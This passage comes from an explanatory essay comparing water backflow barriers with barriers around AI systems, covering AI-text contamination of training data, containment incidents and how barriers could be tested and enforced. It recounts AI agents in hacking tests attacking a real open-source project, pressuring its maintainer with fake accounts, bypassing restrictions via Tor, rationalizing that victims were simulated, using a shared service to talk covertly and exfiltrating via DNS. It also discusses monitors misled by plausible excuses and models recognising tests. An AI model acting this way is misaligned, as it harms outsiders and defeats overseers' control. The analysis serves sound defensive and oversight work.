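A rule based on origin works even if nobody can identify the contaminant, just as an air gap in a water system stops both pesticide and sewage. Since transfer is strongest between models with a shared base, a useful record of origin would show which model wrote each text, not just that it was AI. The risk is probably highest when a developer trains one model on another's output, as in these experiments. Ordinary web text mixes the output of many models with human writing, which should dilute any one model's traits.

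### What each barrier blocks

Some measures prevent AI output from entering a collection, while others only help people find it later.

| Measure | Does it block AI output? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once archive | It blocks changes to existing records | New records written by AI |
| Dated snapshot | Yes, if it predates widespread AI text | Everything published since |
| Record of origin | Only if the archive rejects items without an acceptable record | False or mistaken records |
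| Watermark in AI output | Only if a filter checks for it | Text from models that add no watermark |
| Marker string in a benchmark | No | Developers who ignore it, and copies without it |

Write-once storage accepts new records but does not allow old ones to be overwritten or deleted. An AI agent could not alter last year's chlorine readings, but if it had permission to add records, it could fill the archive with errors that nobody could erase, so only the sensor should have that permission. Restricting additions is harder for a library of scientific papers, because people submit the papers and may paste in AI text under their own names, and a ban on this would be only a policy barrier.

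A dated snapshot avoids this problem for older material. Common Crawl, a public archive, has stored regular copies of the web for years. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the copies from before 2022 as a nearly AI-free comparison. The date has to come from the archive, since a publisher can put any date on a page. A model trained only on such a snapshot would lack information about later events.

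Records of origin can cover new material. *It's All Training* names three training collections, KL3M, Common Pile and Common Corpus, that have stricter provenance standards than ordinary web collections. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also lists watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a developer adds to its model's output so that others can filter it out. Both measures depend on the honest cooperation of whoever produces the text.

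Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, need protection in the opposite direction. A read-only rule would not help, because a model that reads the questions in training may remember the answers. The questions need something closer to Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that researchers behind BIG-bench, a 2022 benchmark, put a unique string of characters in its files so that developers could filter them out of training data. The string doesn't block anything unless developers filter for it. A model that can recite the string has probably trained on a document that contained it, though not necessarily on the questions.

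*DyePack*, by Cheng, Wang and colleagues, proposes a more deliberate trap, named after the dye that banks hide among banknotes. It mixes specially prepared samples into the test, so that a model that has trained on them can be identified by its answers, though again only after the fact.

### When the source is already mixed

A barrier around an archive controls what happens to data after it arrives. If the archive collects new pages from the web, AI text comes in with them, and a one-way rule doesn't stop it because the rule allows data to flow in.

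Estimates of how much online text is AI-written differ, partly because they count different things. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) covers English-language pages, and The Next Web (2026) reports Pew's figure for newer pages. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports results from the company Graphite, which looked only at articles.

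| Source | Text counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, August 2026, including AI-edited text | About 24% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| The Next Web, on Pew's data | English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release | More than a third |
| Axios, on Graphite's data | New English-language articles since early 2025 | About half |

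The share of AI text is much higher among new pages than overall, because the web contains many old pages. Pew's figure for newer pages is uncertain because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these are not a random sample. Visokay and colleagues' overall estimate is more than double Pew's. Two likely reasons are that they included edited text and corrected for AI text that detectors miss. Language does not explain the difference, because they found AI text to be more common on English pages.

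They also found that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Choosing well-connected websites helps only partly, because AI text still appeared on 11.6 percent of pages from the most central sites, compared with 27.5 percent from the least central.

Filtering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an archive collects a million new pages, 24 percent of them with AI text, and its detector catches 90 percent of those while wrongly rejecting 1 percent of the human pages:

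AI pages kept: 240,000 × 10% = 24,000

human pages kept: 760,000 × 99% = 752,400

About 3 percent of the stored pages would still contain AI text, and they would be the ones that look most human. A write-once archive would keep them permanently. Cleaning up an existing collection is no easier. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies of model collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection.

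Even meaningless machine-generated text can get into a filtered training collection. Nepenthes is a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-generated gibberish. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search for its pages in FineWeb, a public training collection built from Common Crawl. The two crawls searched had captured 36 pages of the maze, and one had reached FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents. It included a sentence about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter had correctly rated the page as English, with 98.5 percent confidence, but that rating did not help detect that the text was meaningless. Anyone who downloads that part of FineWeb gets the page, however well they protect their own copy.

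## Where does the comparison break down?

The argument for treating AI systems like customers' plumbing rests on five premises, which hold fairly well for water:

1. Everything that moves between the two sides goes through pipes that somebody knows about.
2. The force that drives the flow backward does not respond to the barrier.
3. People can define the contaminant and measure it.
4. Dilution and flushing limit the damage when a barrier fails.
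5. The barrier does not have to understand what it blocks.

Only the last carries over to AI systems almost intact.

### Unknown pipes

Water needs a pipe or a hose to get back into the main, but people can carry data between networks that aren't connected. Story and den Besten describe moving files across a network air gap on a USB drive as cumbersome and insecure. People still do it because even an isolated computer usually has to exchange some data with the outside. A laptop temporarily connected to both networks can also move data between them.

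People also forget about links, or never know they exist. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' computers without permission. All four happened during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

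Anthropic then had trouble finding out how often this had happened. It had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have been online, and they found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had also been online. One of these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic didn't find until August.

The best reply to this objection is that water systems have unknown pipes too, which is why utilities survey their customers instead of trusting the plans. Anthropic then ran a much larger survey. Software searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged, about 2 percent. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

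An inspector can review a transcript of what an AI model did, but pipes keep no record of what has flowed through them. However, a transcript covers only the model's actions, so it wouldn't show that an engineer had copied a file onto a memory stick afterwards. A survey of data links also goes out of date sooner than a survey of pipes, because someone can connect a laptop in seconds, while a plumber needs a morning to connect a well to a building. A data diode may help a little by giving staff an approved way to move data, which removes one reason for using a memory stick.

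A survey does not help with a link that everybody knows about and has decided to leave open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes Anthropic's own incidents, where the internet access was a mistake, from one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where it was deliberate.

### A flow that looks for a way round

In July 2026 AISI, a government body that tests what AI models can do, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs.

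In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents used the connection that AISI had given them, and none tried to escape from their sandbox.

Water pushes against a closed valve for as long as the pressure lasts, but it doesn't search for another route. The agent did. When restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, got in its way, it bypassed some of them using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The pressure on the agent came from the exercise, which was difficult. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the exercise couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because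 some agents that had everything they needed also broke the rules.

An incomplete set of barriers protects less well against an attacker than against accidents. Suppose a site has ten links to the outside and the operator puts a diode on nine. If accidents strike all ten equally often, the diodes prevent 90 percent of them. But an attacker who can try one link after another will reach the open one by the tenth attempt, so the diodes only delay the attack. A utility can sensibly begin with its most hazardous customers and work through the rest over several years, but an operator facing a capable AI system gets much less from a half-finished programme.

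A barrier made of words worked poorly in AISI's later experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated internet responses. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so the model can continue within its limited memory. The researchers paused the replay when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then edited the summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise.

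Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, it stopped in all but 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. Operators normally put such rules in the original instructions, where they might work better than in a summary.

Hardware is different because a data diode blocks the most capable model as completely as it blocks a simple program. The attacker then tries other routes, such as a forgotten cable or a member of staff. The case for the barrier still stands, but the barrier is only as useful as the survey of the other routes around it.

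Some evidence suggests that obstacles stop models in addition to diverting them. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
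| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical barriers. In one run, it couldn't send email because the network blocked the necessary port, and a test meant to keep out automated programs stopped it from opening a GitHub account. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its reasons were also mainly practical, so its score of zero might rise on a more permissive network. Opus 5 and the later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

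The low rates for the newest models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models recognised much more often that their conduct was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 percent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated.

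### What counts as contamination

Regulators can set a limit in parts per million for the weedkiller 2,4-D, but nobody can set a limit like that for harmful AI output, because the harm depends on who receives the output and what they have agreed to. AISI had asked the agents to break into computers, so their code was a correct answer inside the simulated network, but the same code was an attack when it went to a stranger's project. A filter that blocked all hacking would also have blocked the exercise, which is why AISI had switched off the developers' filters.

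In the replay, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 direct questions when it was about to attack. When its summary included about four of the added pieces of information, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it continue with the task instead, it attacked anyway. Five of the other six models in that experiment frequently did the same. An operator who asked a model whether a plan was acceptable could therefore be told correctly that it was not, and the model could still carry it out.

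A defender of the comparison can reply that utilities rarely measure the contaminant either. They grade the premises and put the barrier where the hazard might be. Much the same happened with the AI incidents. AISI's security staff noticed the attack because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, which was suspicious whatever the data contained. Anthropic first searched its 481 million transcripts for web addresses rather than wrongdoing.

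So the premise is doubtful even for water, and the argument for a one-way barrier doesn't depend on it. But a definition of harm is necessary for anything that must let some AI output through and block the rest, such as the filters on a return path, and water utilities offer little help in defining it.

### Dilution and copying

Sherlin and Beausoliel quote a review by Craun and McCabe of 358 American outbreaks of disease and poisoning from drinking water between 1946 and 1970. In community water systems, contamination of the pipes caused more outbreaks than anything else, mainly through cross-connections and backsiphonage. But it caused few of the illnesses because it stayed within small areas.

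Dilution protects people far from the source of contamination better than those nearby. A Californian labourer sprayed a driveway with an arsenic weedkiller through a device on a garden hose, and at some point the water pressure reversed. He took off the hose and drank from the tap, and he died because the arsenic had not travelled far enough to be diluted.

Data does not become diluted as it spreads. A malicious file is as harmful on the thousandth computer as on the first, and each computer can pass on a complete copy. Forkast, a news site, reports that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and 15 real systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for using the accounts and files it had created. All of these remained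 after its run ended, and later agents, working on the same exercise in separate runs, found and used them.

Copying also makes delay more expensive. If weedkiller leaks into a main at a steady rate, finding the leak in five days instead of ten halves the amount that gets in. Suppose instead that the number of infected computers doubles every day, starting from one:

after 10 days: 2¹⁰ = 1,024 computers

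after 5 days: 2⁵ = 32 computers

Here, halving the delay prevents about 97 percent of the infections. Real infections rarely double so regularly, but the example shows why an inspection interval that suits water may be much too long for code.

In a cleanup, people can remove unwanted data exactly, which they can't do with 2.5 gallons of weedkiller in a water main. Software can search for every identical copy of a file, and an operator can restore a damaged database from a backup made before the damage. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left behind. Also, not all contaminants in water thin out, since *Legionella* multiplies in warm pipes.

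Cleanup works only on things that somebody can recognise, and a search for identical copies misses an altered one. If a developer has already trained a model on contaminated text, deleting files won't remove what the model learned, and traits passed on through subliminal learning may not show in the text at all. An operator also can't undo a wrong chlorine dose by restoring yesterday's settings after people have drunk the water. Cleanup fails for anything that can spread or that someone has already acted on, which makes it more important to stop contamination at the barrier.

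### A barrier that does not read

Water air gaps and data diodes both block reverse flow, whatever it contains, so they stop even contaminants that nobody has invented yet. This is the strongest similarity between the two, and it matters more with AI because an AI system can produce content designed to get past a reader.

The July incident shows how barriers that do read can fail. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise, for reasons that did not support this. In one case it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all for the conclusion that the maintainer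 was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

They call this motivated reasoning, though they acknowledge that their evidence for its cause is indirect. It can mislead a monitor as well as the model. Developers increasingly use AI to check a model's reasoning for anything suspicious, and that AI may accept a plausible excuse. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor probably would not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident at the company. A diode doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't process excuses.

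A barrier that ignores the content of messages also blocks ones people want to send. AISI's agents had to send requests out to download tools, so a barrier that stopped every outgoing message would have stopped those requests along with the attack. This limitation makes the system less useful, but it does not create a way through the barrier.

A person must still decide which side to trust, which direction to block and whether anything may come back, and a mistake in those decisions makes even the best diode worthless. An engineer can make them in advance, with time to consult colleagues and without the AI system taking part, whereas a monitor has to decide one message at a time about text that the AI system wrote.

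### People as a return path

Suppose a pumping station sends its readings through a data diode to an AI system, and the results appear on a separate screen in the control room. The system wrongly predicts that a pump is about to fail, so the operator switches the pump off and the pressure in the main drops. No data goes back through the diode, but the AI system's error reaches the pump through the operator.

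An AI system's output can influence the people who read it, and no device can block that path without making the system pointless. Output is useful only if it sometimes changes what somebody does, and any output that can do that can also lead somebody to do the wrong thing. Biba's rule against reading less trusted data, if applied strictly to people, would forbid the operator from reading the system's output.

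Unlike water, an AI agent can try to persuade people to defeat a barrier. People do defeat backflow barriers on their own, as when maintenance men pipe across an air gap. In AISI's exercise, however, the agent sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. AISI had never seen a model target real people this way.

People also stopped the attack. The maintainer read the code and rejected it despite pressure from the fake accounts, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found little comfort in this because in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

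The maintainer was also in a better position than many operators would be. Open-source maintainers routinely review strangers' code, and this one could examine the code itself and refuse it without losing anything. The operator in the control room sees a conclusion without the reasons behind it, and may have only minutes to act. If the warning is genuine, ignoring it could wreck the pump. The operator's best protection is evidence that the AI system can't affect, such as a vibration gauge on the pump, and enough time to look at it.

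### What a barrier would have changed in July

In AISI's exercise, the barrier had to stop data from leaving the test environment, because the trusted side was everybody else's computers. All 19 actions that AISI catalogued took place on the live internet and depended on that connection.

| Barrier | Would it have stopped the attack on the project? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network air gap | Yes | Staff who read the results or carry them out |
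| Data diode pointing into the test environment | Yes | The same, and harmful material on its way in |
| Firewall that allows only approved sites | Only if it also blocked uploads to GitHub | Anything that the approved sites accept |
| Instruction to leave outsiders alone | In most runs, judging by the replay | The other runs |

The comparison fits the firewall poorly, because programmers use GitHub both to download tools and to submit code. A firewall with GitHub on its list of approved sites would also have let the attack through, unless it could tell downloads from submissions.

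With a network air gap or an inward diode, AISI's staff would have had to choose the agents' tools beforehand and load them, which would have made the test less realistic. AISI wanted to know what the models could do with everything available to a capable human attacker, including the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time and no longer is.

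A barrier would not have made Mythos 5 any less willing to attack. It might have hidden the problem, since a model that can't reach outsiders never shows how it would treat them. AISI's simulated exercises are one way to find this out safely, though the results are less reliable because the newer models can recognise a test.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring the tests as they ran, and it was ready to resume most of them. In July, it had relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm on the 28th, three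 days after the unsanctioned behaviour began.

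## Could the water utilities' testing regime be applied to AI barriers?

Most parts of the water utilities' testing regime have some counterpart for AI. However, AI developers run nearly all of these themselves, whereas a utility does not let a customer such as a brewery rate its own hazard or decide whether it stays connected.

BCVWD's *Backflow Prevention Assembly Test Maintenance Report*, a form from a California water district, covers much of the regime on one page. The tester enters the assembly's serial number, the reading for each valve, and the expiry dates for both the tester's certificate and the gauge. Initial readings and readings after repairs go in separate rows, so the form records a fault even if cleaning fixed it. The customer has 15 days to repair a failed assembly. If no report arrives in time, the district cuts off the water.

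| Part of the water regime | Nearest practice around AI | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of connections | OpenAI's register of running research jobs | The developer |
| Hazard grade | OpenAI's High and Critical capability thresholds | The developer |
| List of approved devices | Government lists of certified data diodes; nothing similar for software sandboxes | Governments |
| Independent certified tester | Outside auditors, whom six companies have agreed to hire | Auditors that the companies hire |
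| Calibrated instrument | None for barriers; experimental ones for models | Researchers |
| Fixed interval | Tests of Australian gateways at least every six months | The agency that owns the gateway |
| Written report | Safety cases, still in development | The developer |
| Power to disconnect | OpenAI's 35-second halt | The developer |

### Surveys, grades and reports

The register in OpenAI's Control Room is like a utility's list of who is using water, without a map of the pipes. A list of jobs might not reveal the shared services involved in OpenAI's July and September incidents, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July, models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it as a message board between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and as a route to the internet. In September,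 an agent exploited a fault in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. A survey for AI barriers therefore has to include every service that both sides can reach, as well as the cables.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades models by what they can do. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach Critical for hacking. An internal group recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can reject the group's advice, but a board committee oversees the decisions.

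These grades leave out what the model is connected to. A utility can grade the customer alone because every main carries drinking water. But the same model might propose chlorine doses at one site and edit a staff newsletter at another, and the chlorine connection needs a much stronger barrier.

The threshold for what counts as harm can also be very high. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what Californian law calls catastrophic risks and European law calls systemic risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reserves the term systemic risk for a single incident that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The outbreak in Nokia, which made 6,500 people ill, might not have met that threshold.

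The draft SL5 security standard by Thiergart and colleagues has something like a list of approved devices. It requires encryption devices validated under a US federal standard, and lists of qualified manufacturers. But it has no section on outside assessment. It adapts a government standard for rooms that hold secret material, and makes the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority. This first version concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, so an assessment scheme may follow.

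A backflow test report consists mostly of readings. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

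A safety case could explain why three layers of isolation should be enough, much as a laboratory's approval covers a model of backflow preventer, but somebody would still have to test the layers to establish that all three were working on a given day.

### What the outside auditors will check

On December 3, 2026, officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

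An audit of "model safety" does not have to cover the barriers around a model. A separate promise is more relevant to barriers. By the same date, the companies will announce a process for internal controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They also committed to minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027. But the controls are internal, and the wording that Reuters quotes does not require the auditor to test them. The audits also have no completion date (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company could therefore meet the December deadline before any outsider had tested a sandbox.

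*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more thorough audits that would cover information security, the company's internal use of its models and how it makes safety decisions. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. The paper describes level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, which is not yet feasible.

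Backflow testers take the readings themselves, so they have less need to trust the customer. A narrow test of an AI barrier could be similarly independent well before anyone can audit a whole company to level 4. The company could still deceive the tester by showing them a network with a working barrier and not mentioning its other networks.

In both trades, the business under inspection often pays the inspector, which creates a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose accreditation for auditors and a body that could withdraw it. California is building a similar structure for backflow testers. A backflow tester has less room for leniency than an AI auditor. A dishonest tester can write down a false number but can't argue about what "safe" means, because the test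 requires the relief valve to open before the gauge drops below 2.0 psi.

### A test with marker data

The manganese experiment at Oak Ridge suggests a test for AI barriers that would be about as narrow. A tester could send harmless marker data from the AI side and check whether any of it reached the trusted side:

marker → each known route → barrier → search on the trusted side

Each marker would be a long random number, so it would be very unlikely to appear on the trusted side by coincidence. The tester would use a different marker for each attempt to identify which route had let the marker through. At a treatment plant that pushes its readings to an AI server, the tester would put markers in the server's replies, in files that a nightly script might collect, and in requests to any service that both sides use.

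The tester also has to check the search program, since a broken one finds nothing and makes every barrier seem to pass. To do this, the tester could plant a marker on the trusted side and confirm that the program finds it, which would be equivalent to calibrating the gauge. Compression or encryption could hide a marker, so the tester should send it in several forms. An unplugged diode would also pass the test, so the tester should confirm that data still flows in the permitted direction.

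Suppose that none of n independent attempts gets through. If each had a probability p of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, with no arrivals | Upper bound on the chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% |

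A bound of 1 percent is not very reassuring if an AI system can keep trying. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 5 percent, p has to be below about 0.005 percent. Showing this takes about 58,000 test attempts without an arrival. A program making ten attempts a second would finish in a little over an hour and a half.

The bound applies only to the routes the tester tried. If the tester divides 300 attempts equally among ten routes, the bound for each is 10 percent, and a route that nobody listed has no bound. The attempts must also be independent. A firewall rule that blocks a marker once will probably block an identical one the next 299 times, so 300 copies sent within a minute provide little more evidence than one. The tester should vary the markers' format and size, the time of day and the load on the network.

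With a diode, the test would mainly check the installation, for example whether somebody has connected a second cable. If any marker arrives, the barrier has failed, and the operator should close the link until the barrier passes the test again.

Some barriers are meant to let certain AI output through. At the chlorine plant, where the barrier accepts a number from 0 to 8, the tester would send a 9, a line of text and a very long message, and check that the dose controller ignored them all. Where an engineer approves the AI system's advice, the plant could occasionally submit a plainly wrong recommendation, with a block after the approval step to stop it from reaching the equipment. Even if the engineers caught all 20 wrong recommendations in a year, they might still miss up to 14 percent in the long run. They might also be more alert if they suspected a test.

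A barrier with several layers needs a test at each layer. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's research environments have three layers: sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If two of these layers failed, the third would still stop a marker sent from inside a sandbox from reaching the internet, so a single test of the whole barrier would miss the failures. A double check assembly has test cocks so that each check valve can be tested separately, and the tester of an AI barrier would likewise need places between the layers to insert and collect markers.

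### Testing the barrier without the model

An ordinary program should send the markers, because an AI model might behave differently if it recognised the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5.

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, which weakens any attempt to build a gauge for the models themselves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents such a gauge and calls test recognition the "blind spot" of every instrument that relies on behaviour. It mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It also cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are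 being tested, so the problem may sometimes be smaller than it looks. Testers of data diodes don't face this problem, since a diode blocks light the same way whether or not it is being tested.

The tester should run the test program on a separate machine, plugged in where the AI system normally connects, because a model that can change its own computers could interfere with a test run on them.

AI models are still useful for finding routes, as in OpenAI's break-out tests. Any route a model gets through is a real hole, however the model interpreted the task, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the barrier works, because the model may have missed a route or held back. Testers could add every route the models find to the list for marker tests.

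### Testing after changes

A yearly test suits a brass valve in a basement because the valve hardly changes from month to month. Both valves of a double check assembly were leaking only 0.8 percent of the time, according to the formula rT/2, which gives the fraction of time out of order for r failures a year and T years between tests.

Now suppose that engineers reconfigure an AI system every week, and that each change has a 1 percent chance of opening a return path. Then r is about 0.52, and yearly tests give:

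0.52 × 1 ÷ 2 = 26%

The more exact figure for such a high failure rate is about 22 percent. The table applies the same assumptions to other schedules.

| When the tester checks the barrier | Share of time with an open return path |
|---|---|
| Once a year | About 22% |
| Every six months | About 12% |
| Every month | About 2% |
| Every week, at a random time | 0.5% |
| One hour after each weekly change | 0.006% |

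The last two schedules both involve 52 tests a year, but when the test comes an hour after the change, a new fault lasts one hour instead of an average of half a week. That makes the exposure 84 times smaller. The 1 percent figure is invented, but the ratio of 84 doesn't depend on it. Testing a change before it goes live would be better still.

Regular tests remain necessary because some changes go unrecorded. An engineer may connect a laptop for an afternoon and forget it, or a supplier may update a device automatically. The water trade already combines regular tests with tests after changes. IAPMO (2015), an association of plumbing officials, joined several other trade bodies in recommending field tests on installation, after repairs and every year. Australia's rules for gateways do much the same.

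Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For a barrier, the tester could include a digital fingerprint of the firewall rules and network settings in the report. If the current fingerprint no longer matched the one in the report, the certificate would lapse and the operator would have to arrange a new test.

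Replacing the model behind a diode with a more capable one doesn't affect how the diode works, but it may raise the hazard grade and so require a stronger barrier elsewhere.

### Who could inspect and disconnect?

A water utility owns the main, so its closest equivalent for an AI barrier is the owner of the trusted side. For example, a treatment plant that sends its readings to an AI company can demand a test report for the barrier and unplug the cable if it doesn't receive one.

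The question is harder when the trusted side is everybody else's computers, as in AISI's July exercise, because the internet has no single owner. For now, developers mostly have to disconnect their own models. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

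The US government has less power over an AI developer than a utility has over a car wash. Tech Times (2026) reported in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* that security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of hacking, but could not block their release. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the AI task force has since told developers to report incidents. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Under California's water rules, by contrast, a report of backflow leads to disconnection if the utility confirms the backflow.

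A cloud provider, which rents out the computers that run AI systems, is in the best position to act quickly. It can see which machines are running and how they connect to the network, and it can switch them off. Its contracts could require a current test report, as BCVWD's customers need one to keep their water. But the provider would be disconnecting a paying customer, perhaps one of its largest, who could move to a less strict competitor. Inspection could also expose the customer's secrets. A developer that runs its own cloud, such as Google, would be inspecting itself.

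Network operators resemble water utilities more literally, since their cables end at the customer's building and they can cut the connection without going inside. They could do this even to a developer that owns all its computers. However, encryption hides most of what passes through the cables, and an operator would have trouble telling an agent's attack from a programmer's upload. Cutting the line would also stop the customer's harmless traffic, and it would not break a link between an AI system and a pump controller in the same building.

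A regulator would not lose revenue by disconnecting anyone, and it could apply the same rules to every developer, including those that own their computers. With a legal right of entry, it could also inspect links inside buildings. But it could not disconnect a developer itself and would have to order someone else to do it. It would also need new legislation and technical staff, whom AI companies can pay more. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and speed.

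OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This duty would not in itself give any of them the power to disconnect someone else's system.

The most workable arrangement would probably divide the work as New York does, where the health department can order a utility to act against a customer. A regulator would set the rules and hear appeals, accredited testers would check the barriers, and cloud providers would cut off customers that failed. For developers with their own data centres, the regulator itself would need the power to send in testers and order a shutdown.

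Such a regime would also need to disconnect customers faster for some failures than for others. A missing report could carry a deadline of days, as at BCVWD, because it doesn't prove that anything has leaked. But if a marker arrives on the trusted side, something has leaked, and 15 days would be far too long to leave that route open. The provider should be able to close it immediately and let the customer appeal afterwards. Some customers will lose service because of false alarms, so a hospital that depends on an AI system would need a way to work without it.
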